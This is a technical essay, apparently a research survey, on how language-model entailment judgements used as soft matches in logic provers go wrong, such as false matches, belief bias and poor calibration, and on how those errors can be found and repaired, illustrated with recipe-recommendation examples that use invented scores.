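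In Goal-Mem, Liang and colleagues have the language model check types, earlier values and entailment in a single call. A reader can see that the system accepted "Matcha Powder" for a variable that already had the value "Matcha", but can't tell whether the model took into account that the memory labels matcha powder as an ingredient and not a flavour. An auditor could rerun each check separately, but the results might differ from those that led to the answer.

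### Do readers find the mistakes?

The experiments on these systems show that experts and programs can find errors in the proofs, but not that ordinary readers do. Toroghi and colleagues themselves judged the LLM-TRes proofs, and three of MATP's authors labelled its test steps. SymDiag's reports went to language models, which corrected more of their answers with these reports than with other kinds of feedback. None of the experiments compared people given a proof trace with people given a prose explanation.

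It isn't obvious whether people would check an argument better as a proof trace or as prose. A trace separates the doubtful premises from the routine steps, so there is less to check. But a proof that looks formal may make readers less suspicious, and even a smooth argument in plain English can hide a gap, as NELLIE's proof about melting iron did. A direct test would insert false bridging premises into some of the proofs, show one group the traces and another the same arguments as prose, and count the errors each group found and the sound steps it wrongly rejected.

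## What goes wrong when the model's judgement is wrong?

Toroghi and colleagues illustrate LLM-TH with a request for "a Mediterranean fish recipe that packs some heat". The right answer is Fiery Trout Souvlaki with Lime, but the system ranks Mustard-Flavored Sicilian Cuttlefish above it because the entailment model makes two mistakes. The first is a false match: the model gives a high probability to the step from "cuttlefish" to "fish", although a cuttlefish is a mollusc. The second is a missed match: it gives a low probability to the step from "souvlaki" to "Mediterranean", although souvlaki is Greek.

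A false match can lead to a proof of something false. A missed match removes a proof, which does little harm if the system then answers "unknown", but many systems give a definite answer anyway. A recommender has to pick some dish, so when LLM-TRes fails to match catfish to seafood, it recommends the shrimp instead. LAMBADA treats a failed search as a "no". In an example from Toroghi and colleagues, it looked for a proof that a Mersenne prime is imaginary, found none and answered "False", which happened to be right.

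### Direction, context and drift

Some false matches run an entailment backwards, for example by accepting a seafood platter as catfish. The underlying fallacy is affirming the consequent. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if everything in the bag was white and these balls are white, it doesn't follow that they came from the bag. The paper tested four older models on 216 deduction problems, half of which had no valid conclusion because of this fallacy or a similar one. GPT-4 recognised 44% of those cases and GPT-3.5 only 2%. Eight worked examples raised GPT-4 to 94% but GPT-3.5 only to 3%. The models had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to reason, and a small entailment model that returns a quick score has much the same limitation.

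Contraposition causes a different error, which made LLM-TRes fail some deduction problems. A model may accept that "catfish" entails "seafood" but not that "not seafood" entails "not catfish". This hasn't clearly been fixed in newer models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models assign to statements respect logical relations, and found poor consistency under negation with every calibration method it tried. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on transitivity and on forward implication, which requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as the premise that implies it.

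A matcher can also miss which sense of a word the context calls for. LLM-TH's types can separate small vehicles from small animals, but they don't help when both senses of a word apply to the same kind of thing. Suppose a diner wants something hot, meaning spicy, and the cookbook lists `hot(onion_soup)`, meaning warm. The two predicates are identical, so they match with a score of 1. The trace shows no soft match or bridging premise that a reader could question.

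Meaning can drift when a proof chains several near-synonyms. In an example with invented scores, suppose the goal is `fiery(lemon_tart)` and the cookbook contains the fact `tangy(lemon_tart)` and a rule written for mustard, `pungent(X) if sharp(X)`. A model might accept "pungent" as "fiery" at 0.80 and "tangy" as "sharp" at 0.85, so the prover concludes that the tart is fiery, with a score of 0.68. The same model might score the direct step from "tangy" to "fiery" at only 0.05. Entailment is transitive, so the meaning can't drift if every step is true. This chain fails because "sharp" means sour when it is matched with "tangy" but strong-smelling in the mustard rule.

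### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, and reject it if they don't. For example, many people would reject "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", even though it is valid. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, and researchers who find it in language models often call it a content effect.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. The four most accurate models had gaps of less than two points. The large gaps in weak models are hard to interpret because arguments with nonsense words counted as unbelievable, which put 122 of the 160 conclusions in that group.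 The published totals imply that a model that rejected every argument would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, a "bias" of 52 points even though believability had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap (46.9 points), accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap may come from rejecting nearly everything.

The competition SemEval-2026 Task 11 avoided this problem by balancing its 960 arguments across the four combinations of validity and plausibility (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). It measured the content effect by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model working alone on arguments in several languages had a content effect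 of 4.16. The effect fell to zero when the system translated the arguments, reduced them to their logical form and let an ordinary program judge their validity. A soft matcher can't use this remedy because it depends on the meanings of the words.

The same bias directly affects entailment judgements. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced the premises in a set of entailment questions with random ones, so that the right answer was always "no". The models still answered "yes" more often when they judged the hypothesis to be true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same tendency, and lower accuracy when the right answer conflicts with what the model judges to be true.

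This bias matters most for systems such as NELLIE, whose goals are complete statements about the world. A biased matcher could accept an irrelevant sentence as support for a true statement about melting iron. The system would then reach a true conclusion but wrongly report that the corpus supports it. In a personal memory, the model may instead reject good evidence that Alice likes matcha, because it has no prior information about her preferences.

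Models also respond to surface features. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists several that push them towards "entailment", including shared words, similar meaning, a short second sentence and a man in a stereotypically male job. Because of the last, a matcher might accept "is a mechanic" as "is a man". Training on model-written examples may not help. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had three language models write entailment data, and found that classifiers could label 86% to 96% of it correctly without seeing the premise. A matcher trained on such data could learn to ignore the premise, though the paper cites evidence that trained models still make some use of it.

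### Would the model give the same answer twice?

If a model's verdict depends on a fact's wording, so does the proof. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many studies in which models answered differently when researchers reordered the information or rephrased a question without changing its logic. In the test by Poddar and colleagues, each argument came in four versions, with real or nonsense words and with the premises in either order. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 52% of the time.

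The best models of late 2026 are still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% (from 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant.

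Text matching is probably more reliable than this, because mistakes about images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development. Still, a matcher in a prover that seems almost perfect when tested once per question will contradict itself more often than you would expect from its score.

### Small error rates add up

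Suppose a proof contains 20 soft matches, each of which is right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

For the whole proof to be free of false matches with probability 0.95, each match would have to be right with probability 0.997.

The search also examines many candidates that never appear in the proof. LLM-TRes, in one of its experiments, and NELLIE both shortlisted 15 candidates at a time, so a proof with three goals would take 45 comparisons. If each has a 2% chance of producing a false match, and the errors are again independent, the probability of accepting at least one is

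1 − 0.98⁴⁵ = 0.60

Without independence, the first probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95 and the second anywhere from 0.02 to 0.90. One model makes all the judgements, so its errors probably cluster. If it judges cuttlefish to be fish, it may judge jellyfish and starfish to be fish too. Clustering raises the probability of a flawless proof above 0.36, but it also means that proofs on some subjects will contain many errors.

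Neither result is the probability of a wrong answer, because a false match doesn't always produce one. The prover may be unable to satisfy the remaining conditions and so fail to complete the proof. A proof can also reach a true conclusion through a false premise, as NLProlog's did with the concert hall.

The share of a matcher's accepted pairs that are right also depends on how many of the candidates are true matches. Suppose a matcher accepts 95% of true matches and 2% of false ones. On a test set in which half the pairs are true matches, 98% of the pairs it accepts will be right. In a search where only one of 45 candidates is a true match, it will accept on average 0.95 true matches and 0.88 false ones, so only 52% of what it accepts will be right. A matcher can therefore do very well on a balanced test and still add many false matches to a prover's queue.

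### Why the winning proof tends to be overrated

LLM-TRes chooses the answer whose proof has the highest score. This favours good proofs, but also proofs mistakenly scored too high.

Suppose five recipes each depend on one soft match, and each bridging premise is true with probability 0.60. The model's scores are right on average but noisy, so each recipe gets either 0.40 or 0.80 with equal probability. The highest-scoring recipe will have a score of 0.80 unless all five score 0.40, which happens one time in 32. The average winning score is therefore 0.79, although each premise has only a 0.60 probability of being true. Economists call this the winner's curse.

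The effect grows with the number of proofs the system compares. Lucky scores are more likely with a larger knowledge base or a search that finds several proofs of each answer. When LLM-TRes compares a statement with its negation, the side with a larger number of loosely related clauses in the knowledge base has more chances to win. Goal-Mem has no scores to compare, but each new rule or refinement gives it another chance to accept a false match.

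### When is the product of the scores a probability?

Let m₁, m₂ and so on stand for "the first match is right", "the second match is right" and so on. The probability that they are all right is

P(m₁) × P(m₂, given m₁) × P(m₃, given m₁ and m₂) × …

An entailment model scores each pair separately, so at best it gives P(m₂), not P(m₂, given m₁). The product of its scores therefore equals the probability that all the matches are correct only under the conditions already given for Garlic Shrimp: the scores are accurate, the matches are independent and no match is counted twice.

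Even then, the product covers only one proof, and a goal holds if any of its proofs holds. DeepSoftLog accounts for this with the idea behind the distribution semantics, set out in *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling* (2011). In this semantics, a statement's probability is the total probability of all the combinations of uncertain facts that make it true.

The earlier invented scores for Garlic Shrimp show the difference. LLM-TRes used the steps from "shrimp" to "seafood" (0.98) and from "garlic" to "kick" (0.40), and got 0.392. The table also had weaker routes, from "garlic" to "seafood" (0.05) and from "shrimp" to "kick" (0.10). Treating all four as independent, the dish is provably seafood with a kick if at least one route to each holds:

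(1 − 0.02 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.981 × 0.46 = 0.451

If the scores are accurate and independent, the best proof's score understates the goal's probability. *TensorLog* (2017) contrasts this kind of calculation with the "extensional" approach, which computes a confidence for each part of a formula and combines the results. That approach is fast but can count a shared fact twice, as LLM-TRes does with a repeated match.

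### Are the scores accurate?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with how often it is right, so that about 90% of the matches it scores at 0.90 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) groups judgements into bins by confidence and defines the error as the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, with more weight given to fuller bins. A low error can be misleading. If a matcher is right 97% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, its error is only 0.02, but its scores can't help a prover choose between two proofs because they are all the same.

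The evidence on calibration is moderately good for small models like those in LLM-TRes and LLM-TH. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) summarises studies that found BERT and RoBERTa better calibrated than earlier neural networks on entailment and related tasks, though still imperfect. Larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested models on finding inconsistent text in medical reports, a task close to spotting contradictions. BERT models with at least six layers had calibration errors of about 0.03, while the much larger Gemma and Llama models were far less well calibrated. Every model gave extreme probabilities. The paper did not recalibrate the scores, which might have narrowed the gap.

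According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training a model on human feedback may make its internal probabilities less reliable, and the confidence it states in words can be more accurate than those probabilities. This fits the LLM-TH results, in which Llama 3.1 did better when it reasoned and then stated a number, although Toroghi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning.

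None of this shows how far to trust a score in a particular prover. The experiments on LLM-TRes and LLM-TH measured final answers and proof quality, not whether matches scored at 0.90 were right 90% of the time. Testing that would require labeling a sample of the pairs that the search compares, most of which are false matches.

### Proving only one side

A prover searches for support for its goal but not for evidence against its steps. It may therefore prove a goal from a statement p even when the knowledge base also supports not-p.

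LLM-TRes also tries to prove the opposite answer, which prevented a mistake in the Mersenne prime example, but it does this only for the final goal. Suppose the cookbook contains a Cajun fish pie with a note that it is mild, recorded as `not kick(pie)`. The prover can still prove that the pie suits the diner by matching "Cajun" to "kick" at 0.90. If it then tries to prove `not suits(pie)`, it will probably fail, because the rule gives one way for a dish to suit the diner and doesn't exclude others. The note contradicts a step in the proof but not its conclusion, so the prover never uses it.

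To catch such a conflict, a system would have to look for evidence against every intermediate statement, including the bridging premises. This could double the amount of search or increase it even more. Logics that tolerate contradictions limit what follows from a conflict, but somebody still has to decide which side to believe.

Retrieval makes the problem harder because Goal-Mem can detect a conflict only between facts it has retrieved. If Alice said in March that she loved matcha and in June that she no longer liked it, the search for a flavour she likes may return only the first memory. The model then detects no conflict, and the proof looks complete.

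### Judgements that nobody can check

A person who doubts that catfish is seafood can look it up. Other bridging premises are harder to check.

Some of the model's judgements concern obscure claims, such as which drugs work against a rare family of bacteria. A reader may lack the expertise to check them, and models tend to be overconfident on such questions. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, about a test of expert knowledge, reproduces results from May 2026 in which the four highest-scoring models had calibration errors of 38 to 51 percentage points.

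Local knowledge may not be written down anywhere. Only the regulars at a cafe may know that its "mild" curry is very hot. An entailment model has learned how people generally use "mild", and it will give a confident score on that basis. Recent changes cause a similar problem. If a restaurant has just switched to plant-based shrimp, the inference from "shrimp" to "seafood" is no longer safe there, but a model trained before the change has no information about it.

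Disputed premises have no single right answer. Diners disagree about whether garlic has a kick, so a score of 0.50 could mean that half of them would say yes or that the model is uncertain. Cotnareanu and colleagues treat a single answer from a model as one sample from the range of human opinion. A proof that uses such an answer relies on one side of the dispute without showing that the premise is disputed.

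In all these cases the model still returns a score, and the prover treats it like any other. A guess about the cafe's curry can get 0.95, the same as a fact from a zoology textbook, and the product of the scores at the end of the proof doesn't show which was the guess. The variables, numbered steps and final contradiction show only that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a reader can easily take them as evidence that the premises are true, especially if the final score has three decimal places.

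Toroghi and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a flawed step takes expert judgement, and warn that people still need to check whether the language model's errors have led to incorrect or biased conclusions. This warning matters most where errors are hardest to check. Most readers will notice if a matcher accepts "is a mechanic" as "is a man", but they may have no independent way to detect an equally unfounded step about a rare disease, a small town or last week's change in the law, and the proof will look just as good.

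## Can wrong matches be found and repaired?

A person who finds a wrong match can override it without retraining the language model. In LLM-TRes, they add a rule to the knowledge base, called a repair axiom, that takes priority over the model's judgement. LLM-TH also lets them forbid a match. Both remedies require someone to find the mistake first. Other methods help with this, for example by asking the model to argue both for and against a statement, or by sending doubtful matches to a second model or a person.

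### Repair axioms

In the recipe example, LLM-TRes recommended Garlic Shrimp because the model gave the step from "catfish" to "seafood" a score of only 0.30. The prover treats the repair axiom, `seafood(X) if catfish(X)`, like any other written rule, so it matches exactly.

1. The prover holds the clause `not seafood(stew) or not kick(stew)`, with a score of 1. Cancelling `seafood` against the axiom leaves `not catfish(stew) or not kick(stew)`, still with a score of 1.
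2. The fact `catfish(stew)` cancels the first half at no cost and leaves `not kick(stew)`.
3. The fact `cajun(stew)` cancels the rest through a soft match at 0.90.

The stew's score rises from 0.27 to 0.90, above Garlic Shrimp's 0.392. The old proof of the stew remains but ranks below the new one.

Toroghi and colleagues prove that this works for any missed match. Let p be the model's score for the faulty step and r the product of the other scores in the derivation.

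score with the model's match = p × r

score with the repair axiom = 1 × r

The second score is 1/p times the first, so it is higher whenever p is below 1. For the stew, p is 0.30 and r is 0.90, so the repair multiplies the score by 3.3. The repaired derivation has one more step, but LLM-TRes uses length only to break ties.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof compares two derivations of the same clause, so it doesn't guarantee that the right recipe will rank first. If the model had also scored the step from "garlic" to "kick" at 0.95, Garlic Shrimp would have a score of 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93 and would still rank above the repaired stew, so the person would have to find a second mistake.

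The proof also assumes that the model's own score is below 1. In theory it always is, but a computer that stores only three or four digits can round 0.9999 up to 1. The two derivations then tie, and LLM-TRes takes the shorter one, which uses the soft match. The tie does little harm because both derivations reach the same clause. The embedding shortlist matters more in practice, because a repair axiom that isn't on it has no effect.

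A repair axiom scores 1 because a person wrote it, whether or not it is true. A false axiom such as "whatever is catfish is a dessert" would therefore override the model's low score for that match, even though the low score is correct. Most catfish live in fresh water, so the axiom in the example is true only if "seafood" includes freshwater fish, as it does on many menus. Like any written rule, an axiom also affects every later query.

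The axiom covers only one wording, although soft matching can sometimes extend it to others. If another recipe lists "catfish fillet", the prover can match that phrase to "catfish" and then use the axiom. But if a diner asks for "something from the sea", the prover has to match "seafood" to that phrase, and the model may give that match a low score.

Finally, somebody has to know which step is wrong. Toroghi and colleagues concede that this takes expert judgement, and they leave open how people would come up with the axioms. A tool such as SymDiag can point to a suspicious step, but it can't determine whether catfish is seafood. The main experiments on LLM-TRes and LLM-TH didn't test repair, so it's unclear how many axioms a real knowledge base would need, or how often a new axiom would make a correct answer wrong.

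### Required and forbidden matches

Repair axioms don't directly fix a false match. A person can give LLM-TRes the axiom that no cuttlefish is a fish, but the prover can still match "cuttlefish" to "fish" at the score the language model assigns, because it doesn't search for evidence against its steps.

Toroghi and colleagues therefore gave LLM-TH a list of required entailments and a list of forbidden ones. A match scores 1 if it is on the required list, 0 if it is on the forbidden list, and the model's probability otherwise. The match scores are multiplied, so one forbidden match reduces the product to 0.

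The request for a Mediterranean fish recipe with some heat needs both lists. These scores are invented:

| Recipe | Mediterranean | Fish | Heat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiery Trout Souvlaki with Lime | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Mustard-Flavored Sicilian Cuttlefish | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Requiring the step from "souvlaki" to "Mediterranean" raises the trout's score to 0.94, and forbidding the step from "cuttlefish" to "fish" lowers the cuttlefish's score to 0. With these numbers, either correction alone puts the trout first. But if a person makes only the first correction, the system can still match "cuttlefish" to "fish", and the next diner who asks for fish may get cuttlefish.

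The published algorithm also has no step that removes proofs with a score of 0, although Toroghi and colleagues write that these "should be avoided". Because its order puts type scores ahead of match scores, a forbidden match with slightly better type scores could beat a sound proof. A programmer can prevent this by discarding a clause as soon as its match score reaches 0.

The entries can also conflict. Suppose one person requires "catfish" to match "seafood", another requires "seafood" to match "ocean fish", and a third forbids "catfish" from matching "ocean fish". The direct match scores 0, but a proof that uses the two required matches as rules scores 1. A program can detect this by checking whether any chain of required matches connects a forbidden pair. A person then has to work out that the entry matching "seafood" to "ocean fish" is wrong, since mussels are seafood but not fish.

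### Asking the model to verify and to refute

Allen and colleagues use the model to look for conflicts, so that people don't have to spot every mistake unaided. For a single statement, such as "ibuprofen is a painkiller", their system asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two answers give four possible outcomes. The last column shows how often the three larger models in their tests produced each outcome on questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

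| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 23% |
| no | yes | false | 36% |
| yes | yes | both, called a glut | 31% |
| no | no | neither, called a gap | 11% |

In one example, Allen and colleagues ask about the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model can't verify the claim, because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers arrived earlier, and can't refute it, because it is acceptable from the viewpoint of European history, so the result is a gap.

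Allowing the verdicts "both" and "neither" made the remaining true-or-false verdicts more reliable. Allen and colleagues compared the two-question method with simply asking whether an answer was true. They used 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. The scores are macro F1 out of 100, and the two-question method is scored only on the pairs it judged true or false.

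| Models | Questions | One question | Two questions | Share judged true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | GPQA | 63.3 | 69.9 | 59% |
| Larger | SimpleQA | 65.7 | 73.6 | 58% |
| Smaller | GPQA | 55.9 | 60.8 | 50% |
| Smaller | SimpleQA | 57.0 | 62.4 | 50% |

The comparison favours the two-question method, because the single-question method had to cover every pair, including the hard ones. A fairer test would let the single-question method skip its least confident answers until both methods covered the same share of pairs. The two-question method also used roughly twice as many tokens. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

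The kind of doubt depended heavily on the model. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and almost never produced gaps, while Claude models produced gluts 20% of the time and gaps 30% of the time. A glut may therefore reflect a model's tendency to argue either side rather than a real conflict in the evidence.

### Beta-blockers and asthma

In the full system, a symbolic program does all the logic. It applies the rules to the known facts to derive new statements, and queries the model about each one. It then checks all the statements with a tableau, a method that breaks compound statements into simpler ones and splits into branches wherever there is an "or". A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, the statements can't all be true.

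In classical logic, a statement and its negation close a branch. Allen and colleagues avoid this by recording evidence against a statement under a separate predicate. If a user asserts `pig(socrates)` and the model refutes it, the program adds `pig*(socrates)`. A branch can contain both and stay open, so the program reports a glut and keeps reasoning about everything else.

They tried this on a knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, with some rules deliberately wrong. One wrong rule implied that beta-blockers, such as propranolol, are safe for people with asthma, although these drugs can narrow the airways. The program derived 712 new statements and asked GPT-4o three times to verify each one and three times to refute it. GPT-4o refuted the asthma claim for 11 beta-blockers and the claim that opioids are not addictive for all 25 opioids. The program found 92 gluts in total.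 In the published examples, the model contradicted a rule, whereas in the question tests it contradicted itself.

The program narrows the search for the mistake, but it doesn't determine which side of a conflict is right. The 11 conflicts about beta-blockers all concern the same claim, so a pharmacist can check the rule behind that claim instead of reviewing each drug.

Allen and colleagues do not report how many false conclusions GPT-4o failed to refute. The errors in this test were well known, and private or obscure subjects would be harder. The model can verify or refute the claim that Valium is addictive, but not the same claim about "compound7". A stew in someone's own cookbook is more like compound7, unless the prompt includes the recipe. Allen and colleagues suggest adding retrieved documents or facts from the knowledge base to the prompt, but haven't tested this.

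### What the soundness theorem covers

The model may answer the same question differently each time, and a theorem about the system has to allow for this. Allen and colleagues solve the problem by storing the first pair of verdicts for each statement and reusing it. The stored verdicts form a fixed table that assigns one outcome to each basic statement. Logicians call such an assignment an interpretation. Every stored table is an ordinary interpretation, and every ordinary interpretation could be stored as a table, so the existing proof that the logic's tableau rules are sound and complete also applies to the system with the model.

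The theorem guarantees that a conclusion derived by the tableau rules holds under every table in which its premises hold. It doesn't guarantee that the verdicts in a table are true, and it would apply even if they were chosen by tossing coins. If a conclusion relies on GPT-4o's verdict about propranolol, that verdict is one of its premises, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the verdict.

The theorem also doesn't cover the effects of wording. In their cover letter to the journal, Allen and colleagues accept that the phrasing of a statement affects accuracy and that verdicts may differ between sessions. Storing a verdict keeps the reasoning consistent within a session, but it also preserves a wrong verdict until someone clears it.

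### Thresholds and abstaining

A simpler safeguard is to reject any match that scores below a threshold. In the recipe example, a threshold of 0.80 keeps the matches from "shrimp" to "seafood" (0.98) and from "Cajun" to "kick" (0.90), but rejects those from "garlic" to "kick" (0.40) and from "catfish" to "seafood" (0.30). Neither recipe then has a complete proof, so the system can answer "unknown" instead of recommending the wrong dish. It can also report that the stew lacks only one match, so a person knows where to look. With a threshold of 0.35, the system would accept the garlic match and recommend the shrimp again.

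*Safin-1.5* filters bridging premises with a small entailment model at a threshold of 0.80, then has a language model check those that pass. It tries to prove both the query and its negation, and returns "unknown" if neither attempt succeeds or "conflicted" if both do. The system answered 91.8% of 1,804 logic questions correctly, ahead of seven of the eight comparison models but behind Claude Opus 5, which reached 93.7% without a prover. These figures don't show how many false premises passed both checks. The 91.8% also includes answers without a proof, because the system falls back on chain-of-thought reasoning after three failed attempts.

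An "unknown" answer can trigger a second attempt. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), a language model writes a proof in steps and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The theorem prover Prover9 checks each step separately and keeps the valid ones. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", Prover9 then tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the valid steps. Across five models and four sets of logic problems, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. On the hardest set, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 78.8%.

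The method never revises a confident "true" or "false", so confident mistakes remain. A soft prover that used the same trigger would have a similar problem. A missed match can leave a goal unproved, which triggers another attempt, but a false match can complete the proof, so nothing triggers a retry. Canoğlu and Qara also use exact logic, so their results concern missing deductions rather than missing background knowledge.

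### A second model or a trusted source

A second model can review the first one's matches. In the earlier search example, the matcher accepted an average of 0.95 true matches and 0.88 false ones, so 52% of the matches it accepted were correct. If a second model rejects 80% of the false matches and 5% of the true ones, 0.90 true matches and 0.18 false ones remain, so 84% are correct. This assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If both learned from similar text that a cuttlefish is a fish, the second will approve the first's mistake.

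Real checkers may also be much weaker than this. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested entailment models on a related task, judging whether a logical translation means the same as the original sentence. The models checked entailment in both directions and took a majority vote. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 75% across four sets of problems. On the set with 75% accuracy, rejecting every translation would have scored 77%. When good and bad translations are given equal weight, the models scored between 58% and 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging whether "catfish" entails "seafood" is probably easier than judging a whole translated sentence, but these results show that a second model needs testing before anyone relies on it.

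A trusted source can check a match independently of the model. For example, a zoological database can establish that a cuttlefish isn't a fish. It is less useful for deciding whether catfish is seafood, because it may use "seafood" differently from the cookbook or not at all. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by giving each data source its own bridging rules, which connect its contents to claims about the world. A database cell containing "alabama" doesn't by itself establish that Alabama has the highest HIV incidence rate; a rule has to connect the two. The source's curator audits these rules, and the system abstains if none fits. For a cookbook, the curator could approve a rule from the tag "catfish" to "seafood" as that cookbook uses the words. This prevents the model from inventing a bridging premise, but people must again write rules by hand.

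### Which match should a person check?

People can't review every match, so a system must choose which to show them. The obvious choice is the weakest match in the winning proof, which for Garlic Shrimp is the step from "garlic" to "kick". If the person rejects it, the stew wins. If the person agrees that garlic has a kick, Garlic Shrimp rises to 0.98, and the person doesn't see the mistake about catfish because it is in the losing proof.

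It is better to look for matches whose correction would change the answer. The table uses the recipe example's invented scores and assumes a person can set a match's score to 0 or 1, as in LLM-TH.

| Match | Score | Correction | Garlic Shrimp | Stew | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garlic → kick | 0.40 | set to 0 | 0.098 | 0.27 | stew |
| catfish → seafood | 0.30 | set to 1 | 0.392 | 0.90 | stew |
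| Cajun → kick | 0.90 | set to 1 | 0.392 | 0.30 | Garlic Shrimp |
| shrimp → seafood | 0.98 | set to 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Garlic Shrimp |

Garlic Shrimp keeps a score of 0.098 in the first row because the prover can still use the weak match from "shrimp" to "kick". Only the first two corrections change the recommendation, so those are the ones to ask about. Most cooks could answer the catfish question immediately, and the system could save the answer as a required match. The garlic question is partly a matter of taste, so it makes more sense to save that answer as one diner's preference.

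Allen and colleagues recommend deferring to people when the model's verdicts conflict, but they didn't measure how well this works. A reviewer who sees only weak or conflicting matches will miss confident errors. The false premise in the Mersenne prime proof, for example, would have passed a threshold of 0.80. Reviewers should also check a random sample of high-scoring matches. If they record which ones are right, they can estimate the error rate at each score and use it to set the threshold.
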